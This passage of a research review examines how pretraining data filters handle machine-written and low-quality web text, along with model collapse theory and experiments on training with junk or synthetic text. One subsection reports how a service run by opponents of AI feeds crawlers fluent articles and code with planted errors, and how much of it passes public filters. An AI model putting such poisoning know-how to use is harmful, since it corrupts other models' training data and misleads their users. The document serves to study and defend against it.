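They also used the leftover junk as a sample of low-quality text. They compared it with better text from the same archive on more than 50 measures, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, and based their own rules on the measures where the two differed. These rules therefore target the junk of 2013, nine years before ChatGPT was released. Machine-written articles, unlike keyword lists, usually score about the same as good prose on such measures.

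Statistical filters have a similar weakness. Some developers use a small language model to measure each document's perplexity and discard the documents farthest from the median. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method can mistake repetitive noise for valid text. It proposes a much faster filter that measures only how common a document's words are. An unusual average often indicates strings of symbols or foreign text, and an unusual spread often indicates a list of nouns without sentences. Neither measure is likely to expose fluent spam, which has a normal mix of common and rare words.

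Filters miss even the older kinds of clutter, such as copyright notices and leftover formatting. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes using a language model to label 20,000 FineWeb documents line by line, with categories for such clutter. The paper argues that simple rules often leave substantial amounts of low-quality text and may also discard clean text.

### The quality classifier

Penedo and colleagues added a quality classifier to create the smaller corpus FineWeb-Edu. They had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in school teaching, with no explicit criterion for accuracy. A page could earn its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contained adverts. The third point required coherent text that introduced key concepts from the school curriculum.

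Rating the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so the FineWeb-Edu team trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper about another filtered corpus, notes that a threshold of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion. Small models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on tests of knowledge, so the classifier selects useful text.

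The pension article would probably fail this test, but so would most of the accurate reports about pensions. The classifier favours subjects such as education and history and reduces the share of business, finance and law. A clear introduction to investing that sends readers to a fake broker might score higher than both, because it is written like a lesson.

DCLM's classifier scores pages by how closely they resemble examples of good text. According to *Gaperon* (2025), these examples were instructions written by a language model and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The classifier therefore partly favors pages that resemble machine-written text, rather than rejecting them.

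### Higher scores from a change of style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style alone could change a classifier's decision. They instructed the language model Qwen 2.5 72B to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers from Nvidia.

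| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Documents that rose from 2 or lower to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% (7% in the paper's abstract) |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

A 6% change is large because FineWeb-Edu's classifier normally keeps only about 8% of FineWeb's text. If it keeps a similar share of documents, rewriting them all would increase the number that pass by about three-quarters. The classifier's average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined, from science to books and literature.

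Some of the increase is justified, because the rating criteria reward coherence and a rewritten page may be easier to follow. The researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some inaccuracies, so some documents may have gained or lost information. But a page can clearly pass because of its style even if it teaches nothing new.

The ratings used to train the classifiers may be part of the problem. Three people rated each of 100 documents by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a newer version of the language model that had rated pages for FineWeb-Edu. The researchers chose documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages. Even half that gap would change whether some pages near the threshold of 3 pass the filter.

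### Fluent text with deliberate errors

Zhang and colleagues tested the filters on text from a service, run by opponents of AI, that gives crawlers fluent articles and computer code with deliberate errors. They collected 2,000 of its responses and checked 322 by hand. Of those 322, 68% contained a false fact, faulty logic or a similar defect.

DCLM's pipeline kept 0.1% of the service's articles, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and C4's kept 50.8%. FineWeb's and C4's kept a larger share of these articles than of ordinary crawled pages, mainly because most ordinary pages are not in English. A formatting rule caused most of the losses, and it removes genuine technical documentation even more often. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3% of the genuine documentation in the test.

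The results for code are clearer because most of it passed. A public filter did almost nothing to separate good code from bad. It kept 93.6% of the faulty code and 95.0% of ordinary code. Among the hand-checked samples, 66.5% had defects before filtering and 65.2% had them afterwards.

Quality classifiers did no better at detecting errors. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the service's articles an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 it gave real FineWeb pages. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of the articles above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of English pages from the unfiltered crawl. The articles also had lower perplexity than FineWeb pages (a median of 31 compared with 42), so a filter that selects for predictable text would favour them.

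These articles mostly imitate technical documentation, so the exact percentages may not apply to false news or product reviews. The explanation still applies to both, because none of the pipelines checks a page's claims against anything outside the page.

### Which machine-written comments pass

Filters can still remove machine-written text if it is repetitive. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, had language models write comments on YouTube videos and compared them with human comments from 2018 and 2019. They combined short comments into longer documents and ran these through standard filters for readability, odd character patterns, perplexity and near-identical meaning.

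The filters kept the most text from the human comments and from a varied set written by several language models, each given a different theme or tone. Comments from a single model without such guidance were more repetitive, and the filters kept fewer of them.

This suggests that the filters responded to variety rather than authorship, although the comparison is somewhat uneven. When combining short comments into documents, the researchers aimed for about 40 words in the varied set and about 200 in the human sample, and length can affect several of the filters. They had also removed spam and toxic comments from the human sample.

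An educational classifier gave all the sources similarly low scores. A general quality classifier rated most text from less varied machine sources as medium, while its ratings of human comments were spread more widely across low, medium and high. A developer who discarded only the lowest-rated text would therefore keep many machine-written comments and lose some human ones.

### Rewriting discarded pages on purpose

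*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides strong evidence against rejecting everything an AI-text detector flags, because adding machine-written text to the training data improved language models. The researchers took pages that had passed basic rules but had not yet been screened by a quality classifier, and had Llama 3.3 70B work out each page's purpose and then write an improved version. A classifier selected the best 10% of these versions, which the researchers mixed with the best 10% of the original pages. About 82% of the rewritten texts came from pages that the quality filter would have discarded.

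The researchers trained models of three sizes and averaged their results over 22 tasks. A score of 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect accuracy.

| Model size (parameters) | Best original pages | Best rewritten pages | Both | Best originals from twice as many pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.9 | 27.0 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion | 42.0 | Not reported | 44.5 | 42.5 |

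The mixture did better than the original pages alone at every model size, and slightly better than originals selected from twice as many pages. At 3 billion parameters, this depended on using 60% original and 40% rewritten text, since an equal mixture scored only 36.4. Rewritten text alone did worse than original text at both sizes with reported results.

Machine authorship alone is therefore a poor reason to reject text, but this result does not make machine-written spam good training material. Nguyen and colleagues chose a capable model, gave it a real page to work from, discarded 90% of its output and controlled the proportion of machine-written text in the training data. A developer who finds machine-written pages in a crawl doesn't know which model wrote them, what it worked from or whether anyone filtered the output.

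The same experiments also cast doubt on whether Wikipedia style deserves high scores from classifiers. Adding Wikipedia-style versions of mediocre pages to the best originals gave 28.5 at 1 billion parameters, slightly below the originals alone. At 3 billion, the mix gave 36.0 or 36.8, depending on the proportions, compared with 36.2 for the originals alone. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used different documents, but these results suggest that a style classifiers rate highly does little to improve the models trained on it.

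Rewriting does not remove false claims either, because no step checks individual claims. The process could make the pension article better written but leave it false. Llama could also fill gaps in a page from its own knowledge, and the researchers acknowledge that this might introduce invented facts. Models trained on the mixture still did better on tests of factual accuracy, so such errors did not outweigh the benefits overall.

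### How much machine-written text remains

Nobody seems to have published a measured share of machine-written text in a filtered corpus. In the unfiltered archive, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* puts it at about 24% of pages, and about a third of English ones. Filtering could change the share in either direction. Take a crawl in which a third of the English pages are machine-written:

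- If those pages pass the filters half as often as others, they make up (⅓ × ½) ÷ (⅓ × ½ + ⅔) = 20% of the corpus.
- If they pass twice as often, they make up (⅓ × 2) ÷ (⅓ × 2 + ⅔) = 50%.

The share in the original FineWeb must be much lower, because most of its 96 archives are older than ChatGPT. Hugging Face looked for signs of machine-written text by counting terms such as "delve" and "as a large language model" in each archive. Like Pew's counts of em dashes, these counts can't be converted into a share of pages.

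Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb and its source archives for pages from a website that generates endless nonsense to trap AI crawlers. Two of the archives contained 36 of these pages, one of which passed the filters into FineWeb. It included the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", yet the language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page in 36 (2.8%) is close to the 3.0% that the rebuilt pipeline let through, which suggests that the researchers reproduced FineWeb's filters well.

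All these results concern public pipelines. Leading laboratories do not publish their filters, and Penedo and colleagues describe such methods as closely guarded trade secrets. Meta disclosed that it used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3, but released neither the classifiers nor the filtered text. Companies with more money may check sources or facts in ways that the public pipelines do not, but outsiders cannot test whether they do or how much spam still gets through.

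## Theory and simulation of models trained on model output

Public filters let through much of the machine-written text they encounter, so new language models are trained partly on the output of older ones and then produce text used to train later ones. Repeating this loop can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy that is distinct from retrieval collapse in search. Researchers study the loop with equations and small experiments. Their forecasts range from useless models to almost no effect, mostly because they make different assumptions about what happens to the old data.

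### A bell curve copied from itself

The simplest simulation of models trained on model output uses numbers in place of documents and a normal distribution (a bell curve) fitted to those numbers in place of a language model. It first draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It then calculates the mean and variance of those numbers, draws 100 new numbers from the bell curve with that mean and variance, discards the old numbers, and repeats with the new ones.

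A sample's mean sits closer to the sample's own numbers than the true mean does, so the measured variance tends to come out too low. For n numbers and a true variance of σ², the average result is

σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (n − 1)/n

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so 100 rounds keep an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. Half of all runs keep less than about 13%, but a few runs with large variances raise the average.

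The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the mean of the distribution it was drawn from. After 100 rounds, the mean's average squared distance from its starting point is 0.63, which equals the variance lost. A hundred separate runs would therefore produce mostly narrow curves centred in different places.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the average variance stays at 1. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even then, the variance shrinks to zero in the long run. This happens because the errors multiply. If one round raises the variance by half and the next cuts it by half, 75% of it remains (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

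### Why rare cases go first

In the bell curve, the rare cases are numbers far from the mean. At first, the chance of drawing a number more than three units from the mean is 1 in 370. Once the variance has fallen to 0.37, the chance is 1 in 1.4 million, even if the mean has not moved, and numbers near the middle are more common.

The same thing happens with subjects in a collection of documents. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a rare disease, and a model writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being about that disease. The chance that none of them is about it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a subject with ten documents in 1,000, the chance is about 0.004%. If the next model learns only from the new documents, a missing subject cannot come back. A subject that appears only once has the same 37% chance of being lost even if both collections have a million documents.

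Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data. The example overstates the danger in one respect, because a real language model can generalise to combinations it has never seen. But real models also introduce errors, through imperfect training or because their form cannot represent the data exactly.

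Total collapse, where only one kind of document remains, takes far longer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show that the expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of documents multiplied by the entropy of the original collection, a measure of its variety. They calculate that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Subjects that appear only once, however, start to disappear in the first round.

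### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement, where each round's data replace the previous round's, with accumulation, where new data are added to the old.

Their mathematical example is linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². That model then labels the same inputs, with new noise added, and the next model learns from those labels. The error is the average squared gap between a model's predictions and the noise-free truth. For the first model it is

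E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Under replacement, every round adds a fresh error of the same size, so the error after n rounds is n × E₁.

Under accumulation, fitting a model to i batches gives the average of the fits to the separate batches. The average of the first i − 1 fits is the previous model, and the fit to the newest batch is the previous model plus a fresh error, e. Therefore

new model = [(i − 1) × previous model + (previous model + e)] / i = previous model + e/i

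Squaring turns 1/i into 1/i², so the error after n rounds is

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

However many rounds follow, this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

With a noise variance of 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the first error is 10/100 = 0.1. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the developer discards the old data but generates more synthetic examples each round (i × T in round i).

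| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with a growing synthetic set | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |

The middle column grows slowly but without limit, so accumulation does not work merely by providing more data. Keeping the old data matters too.

Synthetic data can increase a model's error even when the error stays bounded. Ten batches with genuine labels would have reduced the error from 0.1 to 0.01, while one genuine batch and nine synthetic ones raised it to 0.155.

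Fresh genuine data also stop the error from growing, even under replacement. If a share r of each new batch has genuine labels, then by the same reasoning the error settles at E₁ / (1 − (1 − r)²). In the example, that is 0.53 when 10% of the labels are genuine and 0.13 when half are.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that error can stay bounded when models train exclusively on synthetic data, if the synthetic samples grow fast enough. This is an exception to the claim in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that collapse is inevitable under such training. When the task is to estimate the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, the error after many rounds is the sum of the reciprocals of all the sample sizes used. If the first sample has size n and the size doubles every round, this sum stays below 2/n, but it grows without limit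 if sample size increases only in proportion to the number of rounds. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, proves that the variance stays above zero if and only if the same sum is bounded.

Training corpora have grown quickly. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. But two more increases by the same factor as the last would use up most of the estimated quadrillion tokens, so growth alone cannot protect many more generations of models.

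### Two experiments with language models

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They gave it each 64-token passage, had it write the next 64 tokens, and used this output to train the next model. When they kept none of the original text, later models did worse at predicting real articles. They report the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean either that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues read the published curves as levelling off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. When each round of training included a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor.

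The generated text changed more strikingly than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models produced less varied text, with more of it highly probable under the first model, but they also introduced errors that the first model would never have made.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch in every round. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were machine-written, and "real" means only the text that the models should reproduce. The error on held-out stories rose at every model size under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Models trained on an equally large but wholly synthetic collection still got worse, though more slowly.

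These results are compatible with those of Shumailov and colleagues, who also found that models deteriorated when the original text was removed from the training data, but little or not at all when some of it remained. Accumulation worked less well for image models trained on pictures of faces. Their error rose slowly, and they stopped generating details such as glasses even though the original photographs were still in the data.

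Under replacement, the error rose faster when Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a lower temperature, which makes a model pick likely words more often. Shumailov's team used beam search, which also favours likely text, so its results may partly reflect that choice.

### When a small synthetic share does harm

In the regression example, the synthetic labels are wrong only because of random noise, which matters less as each batch grows. Web text can also contain consistent errors, as when hundreds of sites repeat the same invented pension payment.

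Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, had already described collapse as a change in how quickly models improve with more data. In a second paper, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied regression on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic examples. For large data sets the error is approximately

σ²d/N + p²c²

N is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how much the synthetic labels systematically differ from the real ones. Adding data reduces the first term but not the second, which sets a floor. With σ² = 1, d = 10 and c² = 1, the floors are as follows.

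| Synthetic share | Error floor | Number of examples at which the two terms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 24% | 0.058 | About 170 |

The paper's best-known claim is that collapse can occur when 1% of the training data is synthetic. This is correct in the sense that adding more data eventually stops reducing the error. But at 1% the error floor is only a ten-thousandth of the mismatch, and a developer would notice it only after reducing every other error below that level.

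Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data. Their theorem therefore applies to inaccurate data from any source, including false articles written by people. Machine-written articles that matched the real distribution would do no harm.

They also mixed real and generated children's stories and trained small GPT-2 models on them. Even a moderate share of generated stories slowed the improvement that came with more data. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but they base this on theory, not on the experiment. The generated stories were of high quality, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of training on spam.

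### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three define it by the model's error on real data, which must rise catastrophically, rise by any amount, or grow without limit. Four define it by a change in the output, in which variance vanishes, distinct groups blend together or disappear, rare cases go missing, or material unlike any real data appears. In the eighth, collapse means that additional data improves the model more slowly.

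The rise from 0.1 to 0.163 under accumulation is a collapse under the definition that counts any increase in error, but not under the one that requires error to grow without limit. Researchers have disagreed in this way about a graph of an image generator's error, which doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that made the graph called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

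Average error can also mislead. Xu and colleagues repeatedly estimate the variance of a bell curve whose mean they know, and prove that the average squared error grows without limit while the variance almost certainly vanishes. With 100 numbers per round and 100 rounds, their formula gives an average squared error of 1.02¹⁰⁰ − 1 = 6.2. A run whose variance had vanished would have a squared error of 1, so a few runs with very large variances must account for most of the average.

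Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic loss of performance is unlikely but that models will lose some rare cases. They give more weight to studies that resemble current practice, in which computing power and data sets grow, old data remain, data quality improves and the share of real data falls. The assumption that quality improves is the weakest of these, since public filters barely respond to false claims. Two of the four authors also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they were partly judging their own research.

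### A shrinking share of human text

Few experiments let the human share of the training data fall gradually. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) lowered it over six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated all the earlier text, and they added one new portion of human text and continued training on the mixture. The human share fell from 100% to 50%, then 33%, and finally about 17%.

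They also tested a remedy that ignores any token that the model already gives a probability above 0.9. The idea is that models are unusually confident about text they wrote themselves. These are the scores of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, after training on Wikipedia articles.

| Test | Standard training, stage 1 | Standard training, stage 6 | With the remedy, stage 1 | With the remedy, stage 6 |
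|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 75.1% | 63.3% | 76.8% | 63.6% |
| Common sense | 58.5% | 45.7% | 61.8% | 48.4% |
| Facts from the training text | 64.0% | 69.2% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

Grammar and common sense deteriorated badly. The factual score rose, probably because later models had seen more of the articles it covers. The remedy gave better scores at the start and the end, but grammar and common sense fell slightly more with it than without it.

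According to the paper's abstract, the remedy lets a model tolerate over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse, but the conclusion gives the figure as over 1.7 times. Both figures come from a different test, which covered facts from the portion of text that was regenerated at every stage and counted a score below 75% as failure. The main comparison also lacks a model trained for six stages on human text alone, so some of the decline may come from prolonged training on encyclopaedia articles.

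### Contamination as an epidemic

In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) studies many models that share data rather than a single chain of models. Wang treats corpora and models as two populations that infect each other. Contaminated models produce text that enters corpora, and contaminated corpora degrade the models trained on them. A corpus can be cured by filtering and a model by retraining on clean text, but either can become infected again.

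As with a disease, contamination dies out if its reproduction number, R₀, is below 1 and persists if R₀ is above 1.

R₀ = √[ βᴅβᴍ / ((γᴅ + μᴅ)(γᴍ + μᴍ)) ]

The letters ᴅ and ᴍ stand for data and models. The β terms are monthly infection rates, the γ terms are cure rates, and the μ terms are the rates at which old corpora and models go out of use. Wang's middle scenario gives

√[ (0.216 × 0.340) / ((0.099 + 0.02) × (0.060 + 0.03)) ] = 2.62

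R₀ is 1.10 in the optimistic scenario and 6.63 in the pessimistic one. Across the ranges Wang considers, the cure rate for data affects R₀ most, which makes detection look like the best remedy.

By the same formula, filtering alone would bring R₀ below 1 in the middle scenario only if the cure rate for data rose from 0.099 to about 0.80. Wang's figure of 0.099 is roughly the product of a detector sensitivity of 85% and the 12% of platforms assumed to use a detector. At that sensitivity, reaching 0.80 would require detectors on about 94% of platforms. At the 72% sensitivity measured for Open Pangram on English benchmark texts, R₀ would still be 1.05 even if every platform used a detector.

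These rates are rough estimates, and Wang presents the scenarios as illustrations. The model also classifies a corpus as infected or not, using a threshold that nobody has measured. A value above 1 means contamination persists, but it does not measure how much worse the models become.

Wang examined that last question on a small scale with GPT-2. In each round, Wang fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 2,000 passages that mixed the previous model's output with new human text. After seven rounds, perplexity on real Wikipedia text depended heavily on the proportion of synthetic text in the mix.

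| Synthetic share | Perplexity after seven rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 |
| 25% | 34.4 |
| 50% | 35.9 |
| 75% | 38.6 |
| 100% | 126.9 |

The jump at the end matches the regression formula for replacement with some genuine data, where any steady supply of genuine data keeps the error bounded. However, perplexity in these runs was still rising slowly at shares of 25% to 75%.

Using synthetic text from five models instead of one reduced the excess perplexity from 87.6 to 85.6 when all the text was synthetic, and made no detectable difference when half of it was. All five were versions of GPT-2, so they probably made similar mistakes. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about using several models, based on experiments with up to 16 models fine-tuned from one original.

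### Which assumptions fit the web

Each of the main results depends on assumptions that describe some parts of the web better than others.

| Result | Main assumption | Fit with the web |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues: variety vanishes | Each model learns only from the previous model's output | Poor for the archive as a whole |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues: error stays bounded | Old data remain, and new data contain only random errors | Good on old data, poor on errors |
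| Dohmatob and colleagues: more data stop helping | A fixed share of the data is systematically wrong | Plausible for spam, but filters change the share |
| Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues: skills decline | One model rewrites all the old text at every stage | Poor, since most old pages survive |
| Wang: contamination persists | Corpora and models mix freely at assumed rates | Plausible structure, unknown rates |

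Old pages remain in Common Crawl and FineWeb, but they preserve only knowledge of the past. A page from 2015 can't describe a pension rule introduced in 2027, and Graphite estimates that about half of new articles are machine-written. For recent subjects, the available text may consist of a few original reports and many paraphrases, which is closer to replacement. None of these experiments separates new subjects from old ones.

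Developers also train models on a selection from the archive. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a middle case, in which data accumulate but each model is trained on only a sample. The error appeared to level off in experiments, though nobody had proved that it must.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks in which models learn from one another. A model collapses if none of its data trace back to a stable source. A model that has natural data can also collapse if it receives information from unstable sources. A small change in which models learn from each other can cause every model in the network to collapse. A developer with a good archive may therefore still depend on what other developers' models publish.

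Most of the theory ignores the fact that people choose what to publish. Selection can remove errors, but it can also favour typical content. If writers, editors or a model's settings reduce the variance of each new batch by 10%, and each batch replaces the previous training data, about 35% of the variance (0.9¹⁰) remains after ten rounds, however large the batches are. Sampling error alone, with batches of 100, takes about 100 rounds to reduce the variance as much.

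Accumulation slows this narrowing but does not stop it. When a narrower batch joins i existing ones, the variance of the whole is multiplied by 1 − 0.1/(i + 1). Ignoring sampling error, about 81% of the original variance remains after ten rounds and 66% after 100, and the decline continues towards zero. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions, and that biased selection can speed up collapse. According to *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), interactions between models can substantially change the long-term effect of human selection.

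In the formula from *Strong Model Collapse*, the error floor grows with the square of the synthetic share of the training data, which filters can lower or raise. Cutting the share from a third to 20% lowers the floor by 64%, and raising it from a third to half more than doubles the floor. Both figures assume that all machine-written pages are equally inaccurate.

Developers do not know which case applies to them. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse give no method for telling whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated. Archives from before ChatGPT are almost free of machine-written text, and leading laboratories already hold them, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. But these archives contain nothing about later events.

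## Training runs on junk, synthetic and planted text

Theories of model collapse describe what happens over many generations of models. A developer about to use a new crawl is more immediately concerned with whether a single training run on worse text produces a worse model. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on different text and comparing them. The results depend heavily on what they count as worse text.

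### Short, popular posts as junk

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, took a million public posts from Twitter/X and defined junk in two ways. The first definition used only length and engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. The second definition used content. The language model GPT-4o-mini labelled conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait and promotional text as junk, and its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens.

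The researchers then trained four finished chat models further on mixtures of junk and control posts. Afterwards they trained each model on 5,000 examples of instructions with good answers, so that it could still follow instructions. The table gives Llama 3 8B's scores out of 100 on two tests. In one, the model answers school science questions after reasoning step by step. In the other, it finds information in long texts.

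| Share of junk | Science, popular short posts | Long texts, popular short posts | Science, sensational posts | Long texts, sensational posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| No posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |

Popular short posts did more harm as their share of the training mixture rose, but a 20% share did almost no harm. The science test has 1,172 questions, so chance could easily explain the difference between scores of 72.1 and 71.2. Sensational posts did clear harm only when they made up the whole mixture.

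Llama 3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four models on the science test. Its score was 14.9 points lower after training on pure junk than after training on pure control text, while the three Qwen models dropped by 3.9 to 6.7 points. The harm from junk also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When the researchers reduced it to a tenth of its usual value, Llama's drop on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

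### How much of the damage came from junk

Extra training on any text can disturb a finished model, so Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen posts and with ordinary web pages from C4, the 2019 corpus whose rules FineWeb borrowed. The last column is a risk score for complying with harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Text added to Llama 3 8B | Science | Long texts | Risk |
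|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Popular short posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on popular short posts lowered the science score by 20 points, while training on C4 pages lowered it by 10.6. About half of the 20-point loss may therefore come from further training of this kind rather than from junk. On long texts, the posts lowered the score by 22.9 points and C4 lowered it by only 3.6, so most of that loss came from junk.

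The shortness of the junk posts probably explains much of the decline on long texts. Selecting posts by length alone produced a gap of 16.9 points between junk and control, close to the 18.7 points for the full definition. On science questions, popularity alone made more difference than length alone (16.6 points vs. 10.0), which is harder to explain. The junk posts contained more anger and negative sentiment than the control posts, but the experiment did not test whether this caused the decline.

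The main fault in the science answers was missing reasoning. After Llama was trained on popular short posts, 75% of its 501 wrong answers contained no reasoning (the paper gives 84% elsewhere). After it was trained on posts that were merely short, 30% of its 402 wrong answers contained none. A model trained on brief, punchy text may simply have learned to answer briefly.

The paper's evidence for "dark traits" is weaker. Llama's score for psychopathy on a personality test rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on popular short posts, but training on the control posts alone raised it to 39.7. Qwen 2.5 7B's score never exceeded 3, whatever the training mixture.

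### Whether further training repaired it

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the damaged Llama model by training it on up to 50,000 instruction examples, or on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 followed by instruction examples. The best repaired versions still performed worse than the original model.

| Test | Gap after junk training | Gap after the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 20.0 points | 17.3 points |
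| Long texts | 22.9 points | 9.0 points |
| Risk | 27.4 points | 17.4 points |

The researchers conclude that the damage is persistent and deeply internalised. This holds for the repairs they tried, but those were modest. Training on C4 was also an odd choice of repair, since it lowered the undamaged model's science score by more than ten points. Companies finish their models with far more training than this, on data they choose for the purpose.

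Another test suggests that the damaged model kept some of the ability. After six rounds of revising its answers in response to criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model. Revising in response to its own criticism did not help and led to more errors. However, GPT-4o-mini's criticism may also have supplied some of the missing knowledge.

### Tweets as a stand-in for SEO pages

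Widely shared posts are a poor stand-in for the pages that content farms publish. A typical SEO article is hundreds of words long, and most attract few readers. Under the first definition, a long guide to household cleaning that nobody shares would count as control text. Filters that remove very short documents would also drop a lone 20-token post but keep the guide.

The second definition comes closer, since it covers clickbait and repetitive promotion. Training on text that fit it also had the weaker effect, which disappeared once a fifth of the text was better. Xing and colleagues limit their conclusions to Twitter/X and leave open whether they hold for other platforms and kinds of text.

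The junk left over from FineWeb's 2013 archive is a better stand-in for old-fashioned spam. Penedo and colleagues trained one model from scratch on this junk and another on the text they had removed as duplicates. The model trained on the junk scored lower, which supports the common-sense view that clumsy SEO text makes poor training material. The result does not show whether fluent machine-written articles are also poor training material.

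### Which synthetic text helps

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested fluent machine-written text on a much larger scale, training more than 1,000 models from scratch with up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens. The researchers mixed unfiltered Common Crawl text with three kinds of synthetic text. Mistral 7B, a small language model, produced the synthetic text by rewriting crawled pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English, turning pages into questions and answers, or writing new textbook chapters from keywords and outlines.

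They judged each model by its loss on text from 15 other sources. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Synthetic text | Used alone | Mixed with crawled text | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten in clear English | No clear gain over the crawl | Much faster learning | About 30% |
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | No clear gain over the crawl | Much faster learning | About 50% in small runs, nearer 30% in large ones |
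| New textbook chapters | Clearly worse than the crawl | Better than the crawl at a 33% share in long runs, worse at 67% | Under 5% in small runs, higher in large ones |

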